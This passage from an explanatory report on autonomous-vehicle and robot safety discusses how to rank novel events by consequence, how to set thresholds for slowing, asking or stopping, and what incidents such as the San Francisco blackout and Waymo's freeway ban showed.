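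Rewards may not be comparable between scenes. In one simulated scene, the car changed lanes behind a stopped truck and crashed, which gave a regret of 11.4. In another, it swerved aggressively at an intersection, which gave a regret of 11.7. Nakamura and colleagues considered the crash the worse decision, so they replaced each reward with a probability that grows exponentially with the reward. The regret was then 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve.

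That fix has a drawback for ranking by consequence. If the best action has probability p* and the action taken had a reward lower by Δ, the new regret is

p* · (1 − e^(−Δ)).

If those rewards went into the formula unscaled, e^(−Δ) was about 0.00001 in both scenes, so the new regret was almost equal to p*. It measured how clearly the best action stood out from the alternatives, and making the crash ten times worse would barely have changed it. A model that ranks events by consequence should keep the size of the loss. In the experiment, though, the two versions shared 19 of their 20 highest-ranked scenes.

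The experiment used 96 simulated driving scenes of 20 seconds each. Of the 20 scenes with the largest prediction errors, 35% were also among the 20 with the highest regret. Two random sets of 20 would overlap by about 21%, so the size of a prediction error was a weak guide to whether it mattered. In one scene with a large error, the car kept wrongly expecting a faraway vehicle to change lanes.

Nakamura and colleagues then used regret to choose training data. They retrained the prediction model on different selections from 76 scenes and measured the cost of collisions in held-out scenes with high regret:

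| Retrained on | Collision cost |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10.8 |
| 20 scenes with the lowest regret | 7.5 |
| 20 random scenes | 7.2 |
| 20 scenes with the highest regret | 3.8 |
| All 76 scenes | 1.2 |

Training on high-regret scenes clearly worked better than training on the same number of random scenes. But the collision cost was three times as high as with all the data, so calling the two competitive, as the paper does, is generous. The exact figures are also unreliable because only three of the held-out scenes had high regret.

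Regret is known only after the event, so a car can't use it directly to decide whether to slow down. But regret can be used to label past events, and a ranker can learn to predict those labels from the car's sensor data from the time.

### Combining novelty with estimated risk

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a method for deciding when a robot should hand control to a human, checks novelty and risk separately because some familiar situations are dangerous and a risk model can't assess some unfamiliar ones. It measures novelty by training several copies of the robot's control software on different samples of human demonstrations and checking how much their chosen actions differ. Large differences suggest that the demonstrations didn't cover the situation.

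For risk, they train a network Q to estimate the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action a in state s, and define

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a).

The network learns from recorded steps by the human and the robot. If a step reaches the goal, the target for Q is 1. Otherwise, the target is γ times the network's estimate for the next step, where γ is slightly below 1. Because of this discount, the risk score depends on distance from the goal as well as danger. With a γ of 0.99, a robot certain to succeed in 100 steps would have a Q of 0.37, and so a risk of 0.63.

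The robot asks for help if either score exceeds its threshold. The human chooses a budget for these requests, such as 1% of time steps. With that budget, each threshold is the score that only 1% of past states exceeded.

Hoque and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training with both checks, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 with either check removed and 57 when a human decided when to step in during training. The states the method marked as risky included ones where the ring had wedged against the side of the cylinder, which a novelty score might well miss.

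These results support using both signals, but the rule that combines them does little about harmless novelties. It adds requests for help with familiar dangers, but high novelty alone still triggers a request, so a car using ThriftyDAgger would still stop for the lobster.

### Learning from an analyst

*Active anomaly discovery*, a method by Das and colleagues, is designed to remove harmless oddities. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017) starts from the observation that "not all outliers are anomalies", where an outlier is anything the algorithm finds statistically unusual and an anomaly is what the user was looking for.

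The starting point is an *isolation forest*, a collection of trees that split the data at random. Unusual points tend to end up alone after only a few splits, so they get high scores. Then the loop begins, as *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection* (2024) describes for astronomy:

1. The algorithm shows an expert the object with the highest score.
2. The expert labels it as a real anomaly or as nothing of interest.
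3. The algorithm adjusts the forest and scores all the data again.
4. The loop repeats until the expert's time runs out.

In *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (2019), the adjustment changes the weights of different parts of the forest so that objects the expert marked as anomalies score above those the expert dismissed. This version adjusts the forest only after the expert dismisses an object. If the expert accepts it, the expert is shown the object with the next highest score.

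An expert who labels several objects at a time may waste effort on near-duplicates. To avoid this, *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (2019) proposes choosing top-ranked objects from different regions of the data. A robotaxi company could then review one parade, one flooded road and one fallen tree instead of three parades.

Astronomers still use active anomaly discovery. *SNAD* (2026) describes software that includes it and a newer algorithm called PineForest. A service called Fink collects labels through a public Telegram bot and periodically retrains its model on them. *Anomaly detection in Fink. I. Discovery, follow-up, and classification of unusual sources* (2026) reports that experts disagree about what counts as an anomaly, and the project now plans a separate model for each expert.

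Personal models make sense for astronomers with different interests, but whether a car would have hit someone doesn't depend on an analyst's interests. A company could ask its analysts a narrower question, such as whether contact was likely within five seconds, and check some of their answers against simulations.

The method's bigger weakness for this purpose is that it asks the analyst about the strangest events first. The analyst would see the woman chasing the duck long before an ordinary line of cars outside a school, and might never see the cars. Mixing in ordinary events, especially ones with hard braking or a takeover, would give the ranker a chance to learn about familiar dangers.

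### Asking a language model

A language model's training text describes many dangers that a particular robot has never met. Some Tesla drivers have seen their cars react to traffic lights carried on the back of a truck, or brake for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) recreated such scenes in a driving simulator. Software turned each camera image into a list of objects, such as a traffic light on a truck, and an OpenAI language model, without further training, assessed whether anything on the list might confuse the car.

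It flagged 92% of the 50 anomalies, while two out-of-distribution detectors flagged 30% and 48%. But it also raised false alarms in 22% of the moments without an anomaly, and that rate was 46% on the ordinary drives past traffic lights.

The 92% is less impressive than it seems, because a single alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view counted as a catch. The monitor checked the scene twice a second. If an anomaly stayed in view for five seconds, a monitor that raised alarms at random in 22% of its checks would also catch about 92%. Successive checks resemble each other, so chance would probably catch fewer. When Elhafsi and colleagues gave the language model perfectly accurate lists of objects, it caught every anomaly and false alarms fell to 8%, which is better evidence that its reasoning worked.

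The same monitor caught only 9% of the mistakes made by the car's object detector and raised false alarms in 42% of the other cases. A language model given a wrong list of objects cannot detect the error. An out-of-distribution detector called SCOD caught 80% of the mistakes at a similar false alarm rate.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) separates novelty from danger more explicitly. Its system, AESOP, first turns a description of the scene into a vector and compares it with vectors from the robot's past experience. AESOP uses a larger language model only when it finds nothing similar, and that model decides whether the anomaly calls for a change of plan. In a test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the novelty check, and the language model correctly let the drone land.

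They also tested the second step alone, using written scenes for an imaginary air taxi. Some anomalies were harmless, such as a plane on a known flight path, and others were dangerous, such as a fighter jet:

| Model | Dangerous anomalies caught | False alarms on harmless ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with reasoning | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% |
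| GPT-4, with reasoning | 89% | 10% |

The small model was barely better than chance, while GPT-4 could mostly tell harmless oddities from dangerous ones. Even so, with a 10% false alarm rate, most of its alarms would be false if dangerous anomalies were rare. GPT-4 also took about 19 seconds to reason, and a car at 30 mph travels about 250 meters in that time. These models are old, and current ones would probably be more accurate and faster.

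*FORTRESS*, from an overlapping team, avoids the delay by doing the reasoning in advance. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to list about ten dangers in a given place, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". A text-embedding model turns these dangers into vectors, and does the same for descriptions of scenes the robot has handled safely. For each danger φ, the system sets a threshold distance Δ_φ so that only a small share of the safe descriptions are closer to φ than that. A new scene counts as hazardous if its distance to φ is less than Δ_φ. This check takes about a hundredth of a second.

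The method needs no examples of harm. One test used a four-legged robot in a room under construction, where both people and ladders were acceptable but a person on a ladder was a hazard. Here are the balanced accuracies with three embedding models, and with a reasoning model that judged each scene directly:

| Method | Boat (synthetic) | Car (synthetic) | Walking robot (real) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
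| FORTRESS with Voyage AI | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Asking o3-mini directly | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

FORTRESS wins all three comparisons when it uses the best embedding model for each setting. But the best model differs each time, and a developer can't identify it without testing on dangerous scenes. With Voyage AI in every setting, FORTRESS averages 0.86, against 0.84 for o3-mini, so its main advantage is speed.

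More recent tests look at how image-processing models handle danger. Artham, Gangisetty and colleagues (2026), in *DriveSafe*, found that general-purpose models without special training still do worse than driving-specific methods at identifying and locating hazardous objects. Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard or Anomaly?*, argue that asking only whether a scene is safe hides a common confusion, because a model may answer "unsafe" just because something looks odd, so they ask about hazards and anomalies separately.

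A model could also mention a hazard without responding to it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses 66 driving scenes with an inserted hazard and separately scores whether the model's explanation mentions the hazard and whether its planned path changes.

### A benchmark of unusual road hazards

A ranker for driving needs tests in which some unusual objects matter and others don't. *COOOL* ("Challenge Of Out-Of-Label"; AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) is an attempt at such a test, built from more than 200 dashcam videos. The videos contain hazards that standard driving datasets leave out, such as kangaroos, wild boars and smoke, along with ordinary traffic and nuisance objects. Competitors have to identify when the driver begins to react, which objects are hazardous and what those objects are.

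Typically, three potential hazards are in view when the driver reacts, though one case had 18. The score for identifying the real hazards is the number of correct picks divided by the number of real hazards or the number of picks, whichever is larger. If one of three objects is a real hazard, marking all three scores one third, the same as random guessing scores on average, so a system gains nothing by treating everything unusual as dangerous. The benchmark's baseline picks the object closest to the center of the image.

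COOOL is only for testing. *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an entry whose models weren't trained on COOOL's videos, and *2COOOL* (2025) introduces a follow-up workshop. The benchmark comes closer to measuring consequence than a novelty test does, but its score weights a plastic bag and a wild boar equally. Its timing labels come from drivers' reactions, and drivers sometimes brake for harmless things. Because the researchers chose clips that contained hazards, the results can't show how many false alarms a system would raise on an ordinary day.

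### Learning from very few harmful cases

Because harmful events are so rare, a model trained to minimize its average error can do well by calling every event harmless.

The usual remedy is *reweighting*, which counts each harmful case w times in training. This forces the model to pay for missing them, but it also inflates its probabilities. If the reweighted model gives a probability q, the true probability, assuming the model has learned well, is

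p = q / (q + w · (1 − q)).

When harmful cases are given a weight of w = 999 in training, an output of 0.5 means a real probability of one in a thousand. In theory the weighting doesn't change the order of events, so developers can rank events by the raw outputs, but they need to convert the outputs to real probabilities before comparing them with a cost. Reweighting also adds no information, so if 60 of 100 harmful cases happened at unprotected left turns, the model will mostly learn about left turns, however large w is.

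Near misses add information, but mostly about dangers that alert drivers escape. A developer can train the ranker on them first and then adjust it with the few events that did cause harm. The high-regret scenes in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment worked similarly, since a scene could have high regret without a collision.

Simulation can supply hazards that the records lack. One way is to insert a hazard into a real recording, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* does for testing. The original and edited versions would be especially useful as a training pair because they differ only in the hazard, so the weather, street and traffic can't explain the difference in labels.

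A ranker trained on scenes with inserted hazards may learn to recognize the artifacts of insertion instead of the danger. Elhafsi and colleagues noticed that the elephants and airplanes in their simulated streets looked cartoonish. Mahalanobis distance flagged 67% of these objects but only 31% of the stop signs on billboards, perhaps because the cartoonish objects looked different from everything else. A ranker trained on them might treat cartoonish textures as dangerous and ignore a real elephant. Inserting harmless objects with the same software would help, since the artifacts would appear in both dangerous and harmless examples.

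Invented hazards also distort the base rate. People and language models asked to imagine dangers come up with dramatic ones, and a ranker trained on many burning buildings may rank smoke from a barbecue too high. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025), which tests seven vision-language models on traffic risks, includes a score that penalizes hazards the scene doesn't support. Developers could use a similar check to filter invented training cases. They should also hold out some real harmful events for testing. In the FORTRESS tests, Voyage AI's embeddings scored 0.97 on synthetic boat scenes but 0.73 on a real robot. The settings differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but the gap is a reason not to rely on synthetic results alone.

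### The circularity objection

A consequence ranker is itself a learned model, so if the driving software can't be trusted with an unfamiliar input, it seems odd to trust the ranker's estimate that the input is harmless. The people who build these systems largely accept this. Hoque and colleagues write that learned risk "should only be trusted on states in the neighborhood" of its training states, so their robot asks for help with any sufficiently novel state, whatever its estimated risk. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that one version of their regret score could be badly wrong on extremely unfamiliar data, and suggest adding an anomaly detector.

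The problem is more serious if the two models tend to fail on the same events. Suppose the driving software mishandles one harmful event in ten, and the ranker also misses one in ten. If their errors are independent, both fail on one harmful event in a hundred. But if they share a camera and similar training data, the ranker might miss eight in ten of the events that the software mishandles. Both would then fail on eight harmful events in a hundred, even though the ranker still misses only one in ten overall.

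The ranker has an easier job, because a car can slow down for an object in the road without identifying it or planning a path around it. Hoque and colleagues make a similar point about their risk estimate, which only has to separate risky states from the rest.

**Simpler models.** A small model with few inputs has less room to memorize its training data. SAFE's detectors have only one or two layers for this reason, and the AUROC of the one in the table fell by 0.03 on held-back tasks, compared with 0.13 for Mahalanobis distance. However, the held-back tasks came from the same test suites as the training tasks, so they were only moderately new. The detector also uses the robot model's own features, so it can't tell a child from a mailbox if those features are the same for both. Simple inputs can also leave out important information. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes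 relied on whether the robot's gripper was open or closed and made little use of the camera images.

A ranker based on distance, closing speed and size should transfer well to new scenes, because these physical quantities mean the same thing there as in old ones. A large object in the path of a car going 60 mph is dangerous whatever it is. Hodge and colleagues describe a system by Musau and colleagues that calculates which states a vehicle could reach in the next moments and hands control to a safety controller if any of them are unsafe. The system's guarantee comes from a model of how the vehicle moves, so it doesn't require the scene to resemble past ones, although it presumably weakens if the road is icier than the model assumes.

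Physical measurements can't reveal a danger that depends on meaning, however. A drone can measure its distance to a flat roof perfectly and still land on a burning building. Outside the school in Santa Monica, there was no closing speed to calculate until the child came into view. FORTRESS handles this by using depth sensors for collisions and language for all other dangers. Sensors and their software can also miss an object altogether, as some of Wang and Zhou's takeover clips suggest.

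A scene that is new to a car may be familiar to a model trained on much of the internet. The air taxi results support this, since GPT-4 did far better than the much smaller Llama 2 without training on the task. But researchers wrote those scenes, so the dangers were ones people already know and write about, and a hazard nobody has described would be a harder test.

General knowledge also doesn't include the weaknesses of a particular machine. Elhafsi and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm that put blocks into bowls. The language model was good at spotting objects that looked confusingly like the blocks. But the arm failed about 30% of the time even with nothing confusing on the table, often by reaching for empty space. Reasoning about the scene couldn't predict those failures, but a detector trained on the arm's own failures might.

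The three approaches cover different gaps. Physical quantities help with unknown objects in plain view, a broadly trained model helps with dangers that depend on meaning, and a failure detector helps with failures specific to the machine. Combining them should make it less likely that all three fail at once, provided they don't all depend on the same camera or list of objects. That dependence is probably hard to avoid in practice, which is another reason to keep a separate novelty check.

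## Deciding whether to carry on, slow down, ask or stop

A consequence ranker puts events in order, but a car also needs a cutoff above which it no longer drives normally. The best cutoff depends on how much harm caution prevents and how serious its drawbacks are. Both differ greatly between slowing down, asking a human and stopping.

### The threshold for caution

Let p be the probability that an event leads to harm if the car carries on, and H the size of that harm. A cautious response costs c whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a share e of the harm. The expected costs are

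carrying on: pH

acting cautiously: c + p(1 − e)H.

Caution is cheaper when c + p(1 − e)H < pH, which simplifies to

p > c / (eH).

The right-hand side is the *caution threshold*, the probability of harm above which a cautious response costs less than carrying on.

Suppose H is 5,000 and e is 0.8. If the cautious response causes a loss of 1, the threshold is 1 / (0.8 × 5,000) = 0.00025, or one in 4,000. If the loss is 10, the threshold is 0.0025, or one in 400. The base rate in the invented fleet example, one in 1,000, lies between these thresholds. The car should therefore be cautious at every novelty it knows nothing else about if the loss is 1, but only when evidence raises the odds of harm by a factor of at least about 2.5 if the loss is 10.

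The detector in that example provides such evidence. After an alarm the probability of harm was 1.9%, which is above both thresholds, and without an alarm it was about 0.005%, which is below both. The car should therefore respond to every alarm, even though 98% of them are false, and otherwise drive on. These are the total costs over the 100,000 novel events, 100 of them harmful:

| Policy | Caution costs 1 | Caution costs 10 |
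| --- | --- | --- |
| Always carry on | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Be cautious at every novelty | 200,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Be cautious only at alarms | 125,090 | 170,900 |

When the penalty for caution is 10, treating every novelty as dangerous is more than twice as bad as ignoring novelty. Even when that penalty is only 1, the detector reduces the total penalty by more than a third.

If an event could end in several ways, its consequence C(x) replaces pH, and caution is worthwhile when C(x) is greater than c/e. With c = 1 and e = 0.8, the cutoff is 1.25. The car should therefore slow down for the parked van that hides a crosswalk, which had a consequence of 5, but not for the fiberglass lobster, which had a consequence of 0.01.

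Biologists apply the same reasoning to bodies. The evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls it the *smoke detector principle*. Vomiting and panic usually do little harm compared with the poison or predator they protect against, so natural selection should favor bodies that set off these defenses too readily. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast for the same reason. But the principle holds only while false alarms do little harm. A smoke detector that emptied a hospital each time it went off would need a less sensitive setting.

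### Choosing among several responses

A car usually has more than one way to be cautious. If response i costs c_i and prevents a share e_i of the harm, the car should pick the response with the lowest total, c_i + p(1 − e_i)H. Moving from a mild response 1 to a stronger response 2 is worthwhile when

p > (c₂ − c₁) / ((e₂ − e₁)H).

Suppose slowing down carries a penalty of 1 and prevents half of the harm, stopping carries a penalty of 10 and prevents 80%, and H is again 5,000. Slowing is better than carrying on when p is above 0.0004. Stopping is better than carrying on when p is above 0.0025, but it is better than slowing only when p is above 0.006. An engineer who compared stopping only with carrying on would make the car stop at many events for which slowing was enough.

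Responses also differ in how fast they work and how easily the car can undo them:

| Response | Cost if the event is harmless | Time to take effect | How to undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down | A few seconds | Immediate | Speed up |
| Ask a remote human | Staff time, and a wait that may block traffic | Seconds, or much longer if others are asking | Drive on after the answer |
| Pull over | Several minutes | Depends on finding a safe place | Merge back into traffic |
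| Stop in the lane | Delay for everyone behind, and a risk of being hit | A few seconds | Drive on, unless someone has to retrieve the car |
| Shut down the driving software | Loss of control if the car is moving | Immediate | Restart, often with a person's help |
| Keep the fleet off a type of road | Longer trips for many passengers | Works only if decided in advance | Lift the restriction |

Slowing down often reduces risk with little delay. At a deceleration of 5 meters per second squared, a car needs 32 meters to stop from 40 mph but only 18 meters from 30 mph. Driving 200 meters at the lower speed takes less than four extra seconds. Slowing also gives the car time to see more before it decides whether to speed up again or stop. But it does little against some dangers, as when the Waymo in San Antonio slowed down for the flooded road and still ended up in the creek.

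Asking a human works well if someone answers quickly. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistants who answer specific questions from the cars but don't drive them. The software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The connection typically adds a quarter of a second or less each way, so any long delay comes from waiting for a person to respond.

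The cost c should include costs to other people. A stopped robotaxi delays the drivers behind it, and a firefighter may have to move it. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles. A company that counted only its own costs would set the threshold for stopping too low.

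### When stopping causes the harm

A sudden stop can cause a crash, so stopping isn't always the safe choice. NHTSA's *PE22014 Close Resume* (2024), from the federal investigation of Cruise's robotaxis, covers 7,632 hard-braking events, selected by measures such as deceleration whether or not the braking was appropriate. Cruise's cars contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

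That is about one crash for every 760 hard-braking events. Hard braking therefore carries a risk of injury, though this rate doesn't show that the braking did more harm than good, because some of it presumably prevented crashes. If such a crash counts as 1,000 on the scale used above, the risk adds about 1.3 to c, which more than doubles c for a response where it would otherwise be 1. One of the faults in Cruise's recall was that its software sometimes responded wrongly to a perceived risk ahead, so some of the unnecessary braking came from false alarms.

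The same investigation looked at stalled cars. None of the cases NHTSA reviewed led to a crash or injury, and the agency concluded that the risk depends heavily on where the car is stopped and how visible it is. A stop on a quiet side street and a stop just past a blind curve therefore need different values of c, even if the software issues the same command.

After a car stops, moving again can be worse than staying put. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, but then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly. A car therefore has to reassess its options in the new situation after its first response.

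The clearest example of a harmful safety response comes from Pony.ai, another self-driving company. On October 28, 2021, one of its cars was on a test run in Fremont, California, while the software ran a routine check of the car's location. Computers store most fractions with tiny rounding errors, and a rare combination of conditions produced a small rounding discrepancy. The car was where it should have been, but the check wrongly flagged the discrepancy as a location mismatch and shut down the automated driving system.

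The car was still moving, and less than two and a half seconds later it hit a street sign on the median, according to Pony.ai's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022). The crash damaged the car but injured nobody. Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated every affected car the next day. Although there were only three, NHTSA asked for a formal recall the following February. By then the California DMV had taken away the company's permit, which it restored in late 2022 on the condition that a safety driver be on board.

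This crash happened because the check ranked a harmless anomaly high and the response to it was dangerous. Fixing the rounding code corrected the ranking. The response would have been dangerous even if the alarm had been real, because a car that has lost track of its position still needs to brake and steer. In the formula, e for a sudden shutdown may be close to zero or even negative, in which case no probability of harm is high enough to justify shutting down.

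Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the stable, stopped state that an automated car should reach when it can't continue its trip. California's 2026 rules require companies to describe how their cars reach this state, and how a driverless car comes to a controlled stop if its software can't reach it. Smith wants the industry's definition to include a minimum standard, so that pausing in an active lane, which a human driver wouldn't do, doesn't qualify.

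### The San Francisco outage

In the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars caused trouble by asking for help. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic signals began to go dark around noon. Over the next 11 hours, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area, according to Waymo's filing (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger service.

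For the first few hours, Waymo says, the cars had no notable problems with the dark traffic signals. At about 5 p.m., their requests for a remote assistant's confirmation rose far above normal and the answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for a reply. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and could not proceed without help. More than 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to confuse stops with cars, since 829 cars made the 1,593 stops. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

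*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on the city. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. A third was in the way at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so the queue didn't cause all of the trouble.

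The hotline was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold. They were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to self-driving cars. SFMTA acknowledges that its records can't cleanly separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the outage.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain partly blamed "our system's cautious approach" to dark traffic signals, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

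Both explanations fit the threshold formula. At noon a request delayed a car only briefly, so it made sense to ask whenever there was slight doubt. By 5:30 p.m. the same request could leave a car standing in an intersection for many minutes, but the cars apparently kept asking as readily as before. Besides giving the cars information about regional outages, Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

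### How a shared cause exhausts human reviewers

An example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 reviewers serve a fleet of 800 cars, and each request takes one minute to answer, so the reviewers can handle 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car drives for 100 minutes between requests. The fleet then sends about eight requests a minute, which keeps the reviewers busy 40% of the time.

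If the cars meet unusual situations independently, more than 20 requests will arrive in the same minute only about once a week, and the reviewers will catch up almost at once. But in an area-wide blackout where each car has a question after every 10 minutes of driving, the cars would send 80 requests a minute if none of them had to wait.

The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car can't ask anything new. If N is the number of cars, T the driving time between requests, X the number of requests answered per minute and R the average time from request to answer, then each car completes one cycle every T + R minutes, and

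N = X(T + R), so R = N/X − T.

In the blackout, R = 800/20 − 10 = 30 minutes. Once the jam has built up, 20 × 30 = 600 of the 800 cars are standing still. About 380 are already stuck after the first 10 minutes.

| Situation | Time from request to answer | Cars standing still |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | About 1 minute | 8 |
| Blackout | 30 minutes | 600 |
| Blackout with twice as many reviewers | 10 minutes | 400 |
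| Blackout, but cars ask a fifth as often | About 1 minute | 16 |

Doubling the number of reviewers still leaves half the fleet stopped, but cutting the cars' requests to a fifth nearly clears the queue, because demand falls below what the reviewers can handle. This is safe only if most of the requests have the same answer. That may well be true in a blackout, since a reviewer who has looked at ten dark signals knows roughly how to answer a request about the eleventh. One person could decide how cars should handle dark signals across the whole region, and the cars could send requests only from intersections where something else is wrong.

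The order of answers also matters. If five of the 600 waiting cars are blocking ambulances, answering requests in order of arrival leaves them there for about half an hour. A ranker that put them first would free them in about a minute. SFCTA reports that Waymo has told the city it has created a kind of triage system for operational problems. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, and notes that robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another, so some had to move before others could.

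A car also needs a fallback for when no reviewer answers. If every car in the example stopped waiting after two minutes in the queue and treated the signal as an ordinary four-way stop, about 150 would be standing still instead of 600. Some of those crossings would be riskier than if a reviewer had checked them. The designers should weigh that risk against the harm from hundreds of stopped cars before a blackout happens. Cars could also get no answer if the outage took down the wireless network, and more reviewers would not help in that case.

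### Waymo's cars on California's freeways

On freeways, Waymo's cars made the opposite error and carried on when they should have held back. According to NHTSA, Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones six times in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving and made changes, then restricted it again in May after the seven cars entered the construction zone in the Bay Area. The June software update also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25.

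Despite the update, there were eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to recall documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On November 6, Waymo updated its software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three of its cars entered lanes on US Route 101 near Burlingame that crews had marked off with cones. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates this event to November 5, before the November 6 update. But Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that, according to the recall notice, it happened afterward.

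The other incident that prompted the ban involved a *traffic break*, in which police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, often so crews can clear the road ahead. A Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass the police and briefly drove onto the shoulder. An officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

The Waymo would have lost only a few minutes by staying behind the police, and it didn't need to know what a traffic break is to do that. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car anyway. He doubts that the Waymo would have done much damage, given how good these cars are at not hitting things. But workers farther ahead might have stepped onto a road that they believed was empty.

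The DMV's order, which took effect on November 11, bars Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any California freeway but still allows them on surface streets. In a statement to KQED, quoted in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the agency called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering zones where people were working.

None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision or injury, but that is weak evidence that the DMV overreacted. If the incidents were independent, 11 without a collision would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to 24% per incident. Waymo also says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that figure is an average over all kinds of driving. Even if it is correct, it may give little information about how the cars behave around road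 crews. With workers on foot and cars at freeway speed, H is very large, so even a small p could justify a costly restriction.

Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, according to the California State Assembly. The new rules also let it limit the types of road, the hours or the number of cars, or require a person on board. Under the old rules, the agency would have had to either leave the cars on the freeways or shut down Waymo's driverless service in the state, unless Waymo voluntarily agreed to a limit, as Cruise did in 2023 when it halved its fleet.

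Waymo responded by pausing driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo still plans to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

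On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had fixed before filing. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Rivers reported on November 30 that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

California's freeway ban on Waymo's cars will last until the company gives the DMV evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Keeping the cars off freeways prevents nearly all harm of this kind without relying on the software to recognize a closed lane. But it also makes rides longer and adds some risk by sending trips onto surface streets, which have more intersections and pedestrians.

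## Learning from events that turned out harmless

Each novel event that ends harmlessly is some evidence that the next one like it will too. A car that ignored this evidence would keep braking for every cloud of steam. But people tend to read too much into a short harmless record. Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November 2026 caused no collisions, yet that result is consistent with a collision risk of up to 24% per incident.

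### The rule of three

That figure comes from a simple calculation. If each of n independent events has a probability p of causing harm, the probability that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce a harmless record 5% of the time is the upper 95% confidence bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is called the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons for n above 30, because some were claiming zero mortality in their series of operations. By this rule, a fleet needs 3,000 harmless events of one kind, and no harmful ones, to lower the bound to one in a thousand. If one event causes harm, the fleet needs about 4,700 events in total.

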